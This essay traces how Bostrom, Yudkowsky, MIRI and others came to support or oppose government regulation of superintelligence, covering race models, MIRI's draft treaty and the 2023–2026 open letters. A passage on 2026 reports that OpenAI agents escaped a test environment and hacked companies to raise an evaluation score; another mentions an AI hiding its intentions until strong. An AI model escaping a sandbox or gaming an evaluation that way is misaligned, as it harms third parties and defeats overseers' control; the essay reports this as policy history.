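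Bostrom expected a government that understood the stakes to take over any project on its territory that seemed close to success. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects by theft, bribery, threats or conquest. International institutions might take control instead if they were strong enough when a breakthrough approached. Intelligence agencies did not appear to him to be looking hard for promising AI projects, probably because few officials believed that superintelligence was near. He thought they would start watching researchers once that belief spread.

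He worried most about races. The book describes a model that he published with Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2013. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus *s* finishes first, and its machine is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

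Suppose two teams know each other's ability and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − 0.2, and winning that way is worth less than *s* − 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the rival holds back if *s* is at most 0.2/*e*. When *e* is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as extinction, and the leader can keep the rival from competing only with a safety level of 0.2 or less, which at best leaves an 80% chance of disaster. When teams expect a share of the benefits whoever wins, *e* is lower. If it is 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, which reduces the chance of disaster to 20%.

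Bostrom favoured collaboration because he thought it would reduce haste, leave more effort for safety and make conflict less likely. He thought it should begin early, while nobody knew who would win and everyone had a reason to agree on fair shares. He asked developers to accept a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. Firms could show good faith by promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year.

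All of this was voluntary. Bostrom proposed no statute, licensing agency or treaty, and he did not repeat for AI the case for pre-emptive force that he had made for nanotechnology. He was unsure which interventions would help or backfire, so he recommended work that seemed useful in almost any future: technical research on control, strategic analysis, and building a group of capable and well-motivated people. His views on the speed of takeoff do not explain this caution well. He still thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he wrote many pages about what states might do in the years before it, when a law could have some effect.

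### AI governance as a field

In October 2015 Bostrom spoke about AI at the United Nations. Officials were becoming interested, and the institute's thinking had also changed. According to Sandberg, its members had concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting developers to use it was a separate problem. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had trusted able researchers to apply the right theory once they had it. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war, came to Oxford to set up the Governance of AI Program, which eventually became the institute's largest team.

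Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* followed in August 2018. He defined the field as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI, and divided it into three parts: the technical landscape, including how fast AI might progress and how anyone could tell; the politics of AI, from unemployment to great-power rivalry; and what good institutions for governing AI would look like. He asked whether states could verify an agreement on AI and when competitors would cut corners on safety. The agenda was mostly questions, closer to a list of research tasks for political scientists, economists and lawyers than to a programme of legislation. But unlike Yudkowsky, who in 2001 had treated government as a danger to avoid, Dafoe thought researchers should study it.

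### What set Bostrom apart

A university post does not explain why Bostrom wrote about state action. Vinge and Hibbard both worked at universities, San Diego State and Wisconsin, yet Vinge dismissed laws altogether and Hibbard drafted one. Oxford did not prompt Bostrom's 2002 proposals either, since the journal version of *Existential Risks* lists him in Yale's philosophy department. Oxford later gave him a base that could employ people, and its address probably made officials readier to listen. But it also restricted him. Sandberg describes years of less relevant work to satisfy funders, and the governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's administration. The expansion of Bostrom's institute owed more to the charity Open Philanthropy, which gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Holden Karnofsky, who headed the charity, had corresponded in 2011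 about the Singularity Institute's work.

The evidence that European politics influenced Bostrom is weaker. He is Swedish, but so is Sandberg, who proposed no regulation in 1998. Bostrom presented an early version of the 2002 paper at a Foresight Institute meeting in California, and thanked Brian Atkins, Hanson and Bill Joy for comments or discussions. His boldest proposal, an attack on a country that refuses regulation, has no obvious source in Swedish or British politics. European money supported his institute, but the first grant was for research on human enhancement, and the European Research Council's €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution came only after *Superintelligence*.

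The best-supported explanation for Bostrom's turn to policy is his interest in every kind of extinction. In his 2002 paper, he came to discuss government action through public goods, arms races and nanotechnology, fields in which people already discussed treaties and inspections. But the same broad interest also kept AI off his list of things to regulate, because he compared superintelligence with nanotechnology and decided that the world needed superintelligence sooner. He turned to the politics of AI only after the chapter on AI had outgrown the rest of his book.

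Bostrom's concern with a broad range of risks does not fully explain his openness to government action, since Yudkowsky feared nanotechnological war just as much and wanted officials to stay away. Yudkowsky was also trying to build a superintelligence, and a regulator could have stopped him, whereas Bostrom was studying the risks and lost nothing if governments paid attention.

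## How Yudkowsky and his institute came to ask for a treaty, 2006–2026

In 2006, Yudkowsky drafted "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In the chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) explained more carefully than before why he did not look to legislatures for safety. Seventeen years after it came out, his institute drafted an international treaty against superintelligence, with inspections, limits on computing power and, as a last resort, military force.

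### Strategies that need everyone, most people or only a few

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to finish a task. He thought unanimous strategies were impossible, and said that giving up a technology usually requires such a strategy. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes worked but took decades, and he warned that history books mostly remember the movements that succeeded. Raising a hundred million dollars for a project was hard, in his view, but much easier than changing global politics.

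Laws are majoritarian, and Yudkowsky described a world in which they would help. In that world, the first AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones. Legislators could then require researchers to report publicly how they made their AIs Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but humanity could survive them. In 2003 he had challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that would help, and he now outlined two.

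He did not expect to live in such a world. He thought the outcome would probably depend on the first mind to cross some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. They added material slowly, but the pile behaved differently once each splitting atom caused, on average, at least one more to split. If each improvement in an AI leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, one improvement produces about 1,700 in all and the process stops, but if each leads to 1.0006, the process grows until something else limits it. Programmers who had made steady progress for years might therefore see a sudden leap.

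If the first mover decides everything, a law that most people obey isn't enough, because someone who breaks it may finish first. Under the same assumption, a single private project would be enough, provided that it solved the extremely difficult technical problem of building a Friendly AI before anyone else finished. Yudkowsky said he would switch to a strategy for making most AIs Friendly if no sharp jump occurred, which is his clearest statement of the link between hard takeoff and his neglect of regulation.

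The number of people who must cooperate depends partly on what a builder needs, but his classification treated it as a fixed fact about AI. If dangerous AI requires chips that only a few factories make, the governments that control those factories can stop everyone else. A ban would then need the agreement of a few powerful states rather than everyone, which is still hard.

He also refused to wait for biological enhancement to make people smarter and better able to solve the problem. He thought AI would probably come first, and he feared that regulators, among other obstacles, would block enhancement by not approving human experiments. He reasoned that waiting could be fatal if he stopped working on Friendly AI while others kept developing AI.

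### A takeoff of two years

In late 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He estimated that a processor of the time could perform about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he considered even this range narrow. He expected a fast takeoff, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project might keep its secret for two years, which he called "hardly unheard-of". Hanson also warned him that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war. Two years is too short to negotiate most treaties, but it is long enough for a government to send in the police. Yudkowsky's answer to a slower takeoff was better security for the project,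 so his expectation of a fast takeoff cannot fully explain why he kept governments out of his plans.

By then he had also given up trying to finish first no matter what. That September, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Legg thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky answered that the people who warned him about rivals were ready to proceed without understanding even the basic problems, and that a researcher had to stop thinking about rivals and time pressure. Another reader wrote that if Legg was right, "then we're all doomed". Yudkowsky had chosen to be cautious in his own project but had no plan for stopping other projects.

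### "Difficult to enforce"

In 2010 the institute gave the idea of a treaty one sentence. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that Bill Joy and others wanted global restrictions on AI, and answered that well-designed AI could help end disease and the danger of nuclear war. They argued that these benefits and the competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". The institute therefore mainly promoted Friendly AI, but it wanted others to study international cooperation because the competitor who cared least about safety might win an arms race.

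The same paper contains a stronger reason to doubt a treaty, although the institute did not present it as one. Yudkowsky and his co-authors suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insights more than faster machines. By the time someone had those insights, computers might be plentiful enough to run many fast copies of the program. This would make a treaty hard to enforce, because inspectors can count machines but cannot easily detect new ideas.

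By 2018 the institute was called MIRI and had begun a new research programme. That November its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had included a quiet final run to keep officials and protesters from interfering, but Soares was worried about other AI researchers. A theory of how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal might also help somebody build a more powerful one, and he saw no reliable way to tell in advance which theories would. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of a harmless method, since it keeps track of rounding errors but does not speed up calculations. His example of a theory that did help was probability theory, which nobody developed in order to classify photographs but which helped people learn how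 to do it. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy would at least show others what happens when an organisation adopts it. Soares said explicitly that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone either. He thought outreach could be valuable, but that most people worried about AI were already doing it, while few worked directly on the technical problem. MIRI could afford a staff by then, so its lack of outreach reflected its priorities and can no longer be explained by its small size.

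### Losing hope in the technical plan

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he announced, only half in jest, that MIRI would now help humanity to "die with dignity", by which he meant slightly improving its small chance of survival. That June, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he argued that people could not just decide against building AI. Chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, so if the leading companies held back, weaker ones would later be able to build it. Restraint would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

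Less than a year later he asked for that. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine with "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track AI chip sales and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the moratorium. Bostrom had defended similar force in 2002, but against countries that misused nanotechnology.

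The institute gave its reasons on 4 January 2024, in a strategy statement by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. MIRI had long thought an international agreement would be so obviously difficult to enforce that it placed more hope in a technical solution, despite little progress towards one. By then it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had been more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

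Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed. He did not claim that officials had become wiser or that a treaty had become easy to enforce. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. Yudkowsky was already working to a ten-year deadline in 2000, when he concluded that there was no time for politics, so a short deadline cannot explain the later turn to policy.

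In a note to the same statement, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed, arguing that the institute was better at research than at public campaigning. She expected more from persuading the AI companies and from technical work on safety standards than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. MIRI nevertheless made policy and communications its priorities. In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba 2024) described the institute's objective as persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

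Yudkowsky and Soares now also believed that humanity should enhance human minds and leave the technical problem to the enhanced people, rather than try to solve it at its present level of intelligence. Yudkowsky had rejected this plan in 2008 because others would not wait, but an enforceable moratorium would make everyone wait.

### The draft agreement

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. Hibbard had made a similar admission when he sent his draft to SL4.

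In November 2025 four members of MIRI's governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and a technical body would do the monitoring. The main limits are on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

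| | Hibbard's draft, 2003 | MIRI's draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Learning machines that perform 10^15 operations per second | Training runs of more than 10^24 operations in total |
| Above the limit | A government project, and perhaps licensed private ones | Nobody may train |
| Lower limit | None for learning machines | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 operations |
| Hardware | Certificates for fast chips in large clusters, or controls on their sale | Monitored sites for clusters larger than 16 H100 chips; tracking of new AI chips |
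| Goal of the AI | Human happiness | No rule |
| Duration | Until a safe superintelligence can guard against unsafe ones | Until people know how to build one safely |

The limits on chips and on training support each other. Nvidia's H100 chip runs at about Hibbard's limit, and sixteen of them perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At full speed they would reach the monitoring level in about a week and the prohibited level in two years, so someone with a cluster just small enough to avoid inspection could cheat, but only slowly. A single machine at Hibbard's limit would need more than 30 years to reach the prohibited level. His limit on a machine's speed was stricter than MIRI's, but he would have let a government exceed it, and MIRI would not.

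The draft is much stricter than existing law. It would forbid new training runs one-tenth the size of those that the European Union only regulates. Companies had trained about 30 models above the European threshold by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about four times the computation that the draft allows.

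The proposal also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers get around the other limits. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the four authors thought might be impossible and was "certainly not morally desirable". They therefore want to stop research on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over many locations. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue.

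If inspectors or intelligence agencies suspected cheating, a state could demand an inspection at short notice. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, or in an emergency, they could use cyberattacks or military force against the facilities. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the forbidden work stopped. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

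### MIRI's answers to the arguments of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that no court could verify whether an AI was Friendly, and MIRI still agrees. The inspectors it proposes would check how many chips a site has and what the chips are doing, which they can do without a theory of minds. But they would also have to tell training from ordinary use, which would require continuing physical access to the chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

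In his argument about ever cheaper computing, Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could stop computers from improving. MIRI's answer depends on how the chip industry later developed. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Few industries have such narrow bottlenecks, and Yudkowsky could hardly have planned around these in 2001. By 2010 the institute could at least have considered the possibility, but it still thought of AI mainly as a software problem. Hibbard had proposed watching chip factories in 2003, long before AI depended so heavily on them.

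Yudkowsky objected that Joy's "we" had no united humanity behind it, so a ban could never hold. MIRI is now trying to build that unity, starting with the two countries that lead in AI. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore accept Yudkowsky's claim that a ban has to cover the whole world, but they think that two powerful states could persuade or compel the rest. In 2001 Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of a ban to stop nuclear weapons first. MIRI's draft treaty borrows many of its methods from nuclear treaties, such as exchanging information and monitoring factories. Those treaties kept the number of nuclear states small but did not prevent North Korea from building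 a bomb, whereas MIRI's draft has to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

The remaining argument concerned competence. Yudkowsky had trusted the most capable researchers over any committee, but MIRI no longer trusts either. The draft states that nobody knows how to give advanced AIs human values, "including regulators or an international standards body", and that companies cannot even stop users from tricking today's models into answering forbidden questions. A ban on building superintelligence does not require officials to know how to build it well.

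The research controls raise the problem of competence again, because officials would have to decide which research makes general AI more capable and which makes it safer. In 2018 MIRI kept its safety research private because its researchers could not predict which insights would lead to more powerful AI. A panel of officials would face the same uncertainty about thousands of projects that it understood less well. The panel could forbid anything doubtful, but this might also stop safety work, as Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that a ban would. Specialists at the technical body could update the definitions as they learned more, which would help with outdated rules but not with discoveries that nobody can foresee.

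### Objections to the treaty

Some people object that countries outside the agreement would build superintelligence anyway. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere, so not every country needs to join. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the coalition as a defensive alliance like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison is more convincing once the members agree on the threat. In 2025 he and his co-authors conceded that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

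In its May 2026 summary, MIRI proposed smaller steps towards an agreement. The two governments could first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between their officials and notify each other before major training runs. MIRI also argued that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a change in public opinion produces it. Some treaties did come about this way, but they don't show when such a change will happen, and the draft's authors admit that delay could weaken their plan. Because the plan limits training, it would offer much less protection once somebody had trained an AI that could do AI research by itself.

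Other objections are about harm the treaty could do even if it succeeded. The draft would centralise AI hardware and track researchers, and governments could misuse both powers. Scher and his colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. That could happen only if someone can make a superintelligence obey, which MIRI thinks nobody can do with current methods. Readers who doubt MIRI on this have the most reason to worry about concentrated private power, but less reason to accept such a drastic treaty.

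MIRI's critics also ask why the halt must last for decades if early AIs could do the safety research themselves. MIRI answers that AIs might become too dangerous to trust before they are able to solve the problem. It concedes that a much more cautious industry might succeed this way, but calls the approach an irresponsible gamble. Because MIRI chose and worded these objections itself, a determined opponent would probably press some of them harder, especially the risk of war. A strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty is meant to prevent. The United States and China would also each have a veto, which makes enforcement against either of them doubtful.

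### What Yudkowsky kept

Yudkowsky seems to have kept his belief in a fast takeoff. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan published by Econlib (2016), he still thought it more plausible than not that AIs might gain capability very quickly, though he allowed that people could deliberately try to prevent this. His colleagues warned in a 2025 draft that AIs doing AI research might produce a much smarter AI in "months or a few years". That is slower than the two days he expected in 2000 but close to the two years he allowed for in 2008, and still too short to begin negotiations after the process has started.

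The same belief can therefore make laws look useless or give states a reason to act well before a takeoff begins. MIRI now draws the second conclusion, setting its limits low and asking for a halt while AI still depends on human researchers.

The evidence about his politics is thinner. He supported Libertarian candidates in 2000. In a 2008 list of his positions, he called himself "strongly individualistic" and said that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. Even then, he did not want programmers to build libertarianism or any other political system into an AI. He has not clearly renounced these views. His colleagues also seem reluctant to restrict others. They consider bans on research "normally a bad idea" and make an exception for superintelligence because they think it uniquely dangerous. A libertarian can accept that exception for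 the same reason as laws against reckless driving, which is that the activity endangers other people.

If Yudkowsky kept both beliefs, neither alone can explain why he opposed regulation in 2001. But his confidence in a technical solution changed. In 2001 he thought able researchers could make the first superintelligence safe and officials would get in their way. By 2023 he thought no one, including the researchers at his own institute, was close to knowing how to make it safe.

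## Other heirs who ask for regulation and heirs who oppose it, 2014–2026

Yudkowsky turned to governments only after he had lost hope in a private solution. Some well-known people who had never belonged to the circle, but had learned about superintelligence from its books, asked for regulation years before he did. Several people who had belonged to the circle or paid for its work continued to oppose regulation.

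### Elon Musk and Sam Altman, 2014–2015

According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), Musk told an audience member who asked about AI at MIT on 24 October 2014 that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". He added that he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, but did not explain what the overseers would do. He had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter that August.

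Sam Altman went into more detail the following March, when he was president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that "the US government, and all other governments, should regulate" its development. He generally thought that governments regulated technology too much, but made an exception where human survival was at stake.

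Altman wanted a new agency because he thought the US government had lost the trust of the technology industry. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do without revealing how they worked. Beyond some checkpoint, developers would have to use computers with no outside connection and get human approval for each round of self-improvement. He doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents. He also wanted the first superhuman machine to have a rule against harming humanity, like the one in Asimov's stories, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it in. The Singularity Institute had warned for years that politicians would ask for such a rule.

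But the rest of Altman's proposal did not depend on that rule. Inspectors could check what a company's systems can do even if nobody has a theory of safe goals. He also thought a large, well-funded group was more likely to succeed than "a lone wolf in a garage", and such a group would be easier to find. He expected American companies' lead to outweigh the burden of a little regulation.

Altman had ties to the circle, though he was not a member. He recommended Bostrom's book and thanked three people with some connection to Yudkowsky's institute for reading his drafts: Luke Muehlhauser, its director, and Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who had been in contact with it in 2011. He seems not to have encountered the older idea that only a private project could help, or not to have been persuaded by it.

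### Katja Grace on why her community had dismissed the idea

Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a research project that began with MIRI's support, and she credits Bostrom and Yudkowsky with convincing her to worry about AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022), she argued that people who feared extinction had hardly considered trying to slow the technology down. She described people who had spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good machine but thought it delusional to hope that many people could agree not to build a bad one. She asked them to be as ambitious about reaching that agreement as they were about designing the good machine.

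Her list of the reasons she had heard is the best inside account of why the community neglected the subject. Several of the reasons resemble what Vinge and Yudkowsky had written decades earlier: a careful country would lose an arms race to a careless one, the whole world could not coordinate, and regulators would not understand what they were regulating. Others were that delay would only postpone death by a few years, that safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives, and that nobody could persuade enough people.

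One new reason not to campaign for slower progress was that many people who worked on AI safety now had friends at the companies building AI, and they feared that such a campaign would look like a betrayal. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought that seeking regulation would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Nobody on SL4 had needed to worry about this, since the companies did not exist. Grace answered that many AI researchers feared extinction themselves, and that researchers had no right to endanger everyone else.

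She also suspected that people had motives they were less willing to defend. Some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from ageing. Others disliked siding with opponents of technology, or found building minds too interesting to resist. She said these were impressions from her own conversations, and it is unknown how common each motive was.

Grace thought the arms-race argument misdescribed the incentives. Suppose a country loses 1 by building AI, and takes 10 from its rival if it builds alone. Each country then does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if either country builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 and neither takes anything from the other. Building alone is then worth −1, which is worse than the 0 that each gets if neither builds. If the rival builds, however, building is worth −6 and holding back is worth −10.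 Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do, so talking to the rival becomes useful.

On these figures, restraint can hold only if the chance of disaster exceeds 45 per cent. The median AI researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which would leave an ordinary arms race. But she said the model's figures were invented and that the loss from extinction is far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from disaster is set at 100 instead of 10, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent, within the researchers' range. The model does not settle who is right, but it shows that rivalry alone is not enough to prove a ban futile.

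She also gave examples of governments and scientists holding back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different politics avoided cloning people without needing a treaty. These examples are weaker for AI because a cloned child gives no country power over others, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2001.

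She had a stronger answer to the complaint that regulators are ignorant. A clumsy rule may fail to make a technology safe, she argued, but it will usually slow it down. Yudkowsky had wanted any law to produce a Friendly AI, which is much harder than delaying the technology.

### The two public statements of 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace published. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, published the open letter for a six-month pause that Yudkowsky thought too weak. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop quickly. They also wanted AI regulators to track large concentrations of computing power. Musk signed the letter, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Tallinn, who had donated to Yudkowsky's institute,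 was a direct link between the letter and the circle.

No major company paused. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada two weeks before the letter appeared.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a newer nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority". Its signers included Altman, Amodei and Shane Legg, who had questioned Yudkowsky's plan in 2008. The statement did not mention regulation, so people could agree about the danger while disagreeing about the remedy, which by then divided them more.

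Altman did support regulation that spring. On 16 May he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) reported that less than a week later he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Hibbard had made the same comparison in 2003. The three wanted smaller companies to remain free of such rules, and thought that trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult.

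Altman did not hold this position consistently. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous."

### The employees' letter and Amodei's call, 2026

Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, moved from modest proposals to larger ones within a year. In January 2026, he wrote that the right place to start was legislation requiring AI companies to be open about their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to greet another tree. He argued that officials should hurry because progress was fast, whereas Yudkowsky had used the speed of a takeoff to explain why a private team should finish before officials could react.

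The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

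A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted to be able to slow development if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

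A tally made that evening, which Mowshowitz reproduces, found 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, only about 4 per cent of the three companies' staff. They included senior figures such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the moment when AIs can build better AIs to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", much as Yudkowsky had done in 2008.

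MIRI's Nate Soares thought the signers had been too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the mention of security measures, which he considered useless once machines began to improve themselves. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness because it let people with different estimates of the danger sign.

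In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), described his proposal as a call for a global slowdown and reported that Musk and Altman endorsed the idea.

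### Robin Hanson and the debate of 2008

Hanson is the most useful opponent to study, because he doubted the sudden takeoff that had made laws seem pointless to others. In his debate with Yudkowsky in November and December 2008, he started from economic history. The world economy had grown slowly under hunting, faster under farming and much faster under industry. If machines brought another jump of similar size, the economy might double every week to month instead of about every 15 years. Even at that speed, many firms and countries would grow together, trading parts and copying each other's improvements.

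He tested Yudkowsky's theory on the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's laboratory produced the computer mouse and early hypertext, but it did not outgrow the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky replied that the mouse had done little to make Engelbart more intelligent, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would improve its ability to make further improvements. He also pointed out that evolution had produced human abilities through fairly small changes to an ape's brain.

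They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of knowledge, which no single team could gather quickly, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter more. Later events partly supported both views. The leading systems learned from enormous amounts of text with a fairly general method instead of relying on hand-entered rules. But they also required heavy spending, and several companies reached similar abilities at about the same time, as Hanson's view implied.

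Hanson believed that society would have warning, yet he opposed the 2023 moratorium. In an essay for *Quillette* that April, he argued that people could deal with the faults of AIs as they appeared, as they had with cars and aircraft, because engineers can rarely solve a machine's problems before they know its details. He expected AIs to have different values from people today, but he expected the same of human descendants. He worried more about a world that regulated change so strictly that it stagnated.

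That February Hanson had proposed a legal remedy. Courts would award heavier damages for an accident the more it resembled a step towards a runaway AI, and developers would have to carry insurance against such claims. Insurers would then have a financial reason to watch for danger. Hanson therefore accepts laws on AI but prefers ones that don't require an official to judge a design in advance. His remedy works only if smaller accidents come before a fatal one, because no court can award damages after extinction. A machine that hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them may cause no smaller accidents.

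Laws seem more practical to someone who expects a gradual takeoff, but they can also seem unnecessary, as they did to Hanson but not to Hibbard.

### Max More, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen

Max More's objection has changed little since he answered Bill Joy in 2000. In 2004 he set out the Proactionary Principle, under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to count the benefits people would lose as well as the harms they might avoid. He applied this reasoning to AI in "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress" (2023), written after the pause letter. More, who ran the cryonics organisation Alcor for most of the 2010s, thinks that delaying technology causes deaths.

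About 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day. If superintelligence ended all such deaths as soon as it arrived, a six-month pause would lead to roughly 18 million more deaths, or 0.2 per cent of the world's population. A pause that lowered the risk of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point would therefore prevent more deaths among people now living than it caused. More's argument works if he is right that the risk is tiny, or that a pause would not reduce it.

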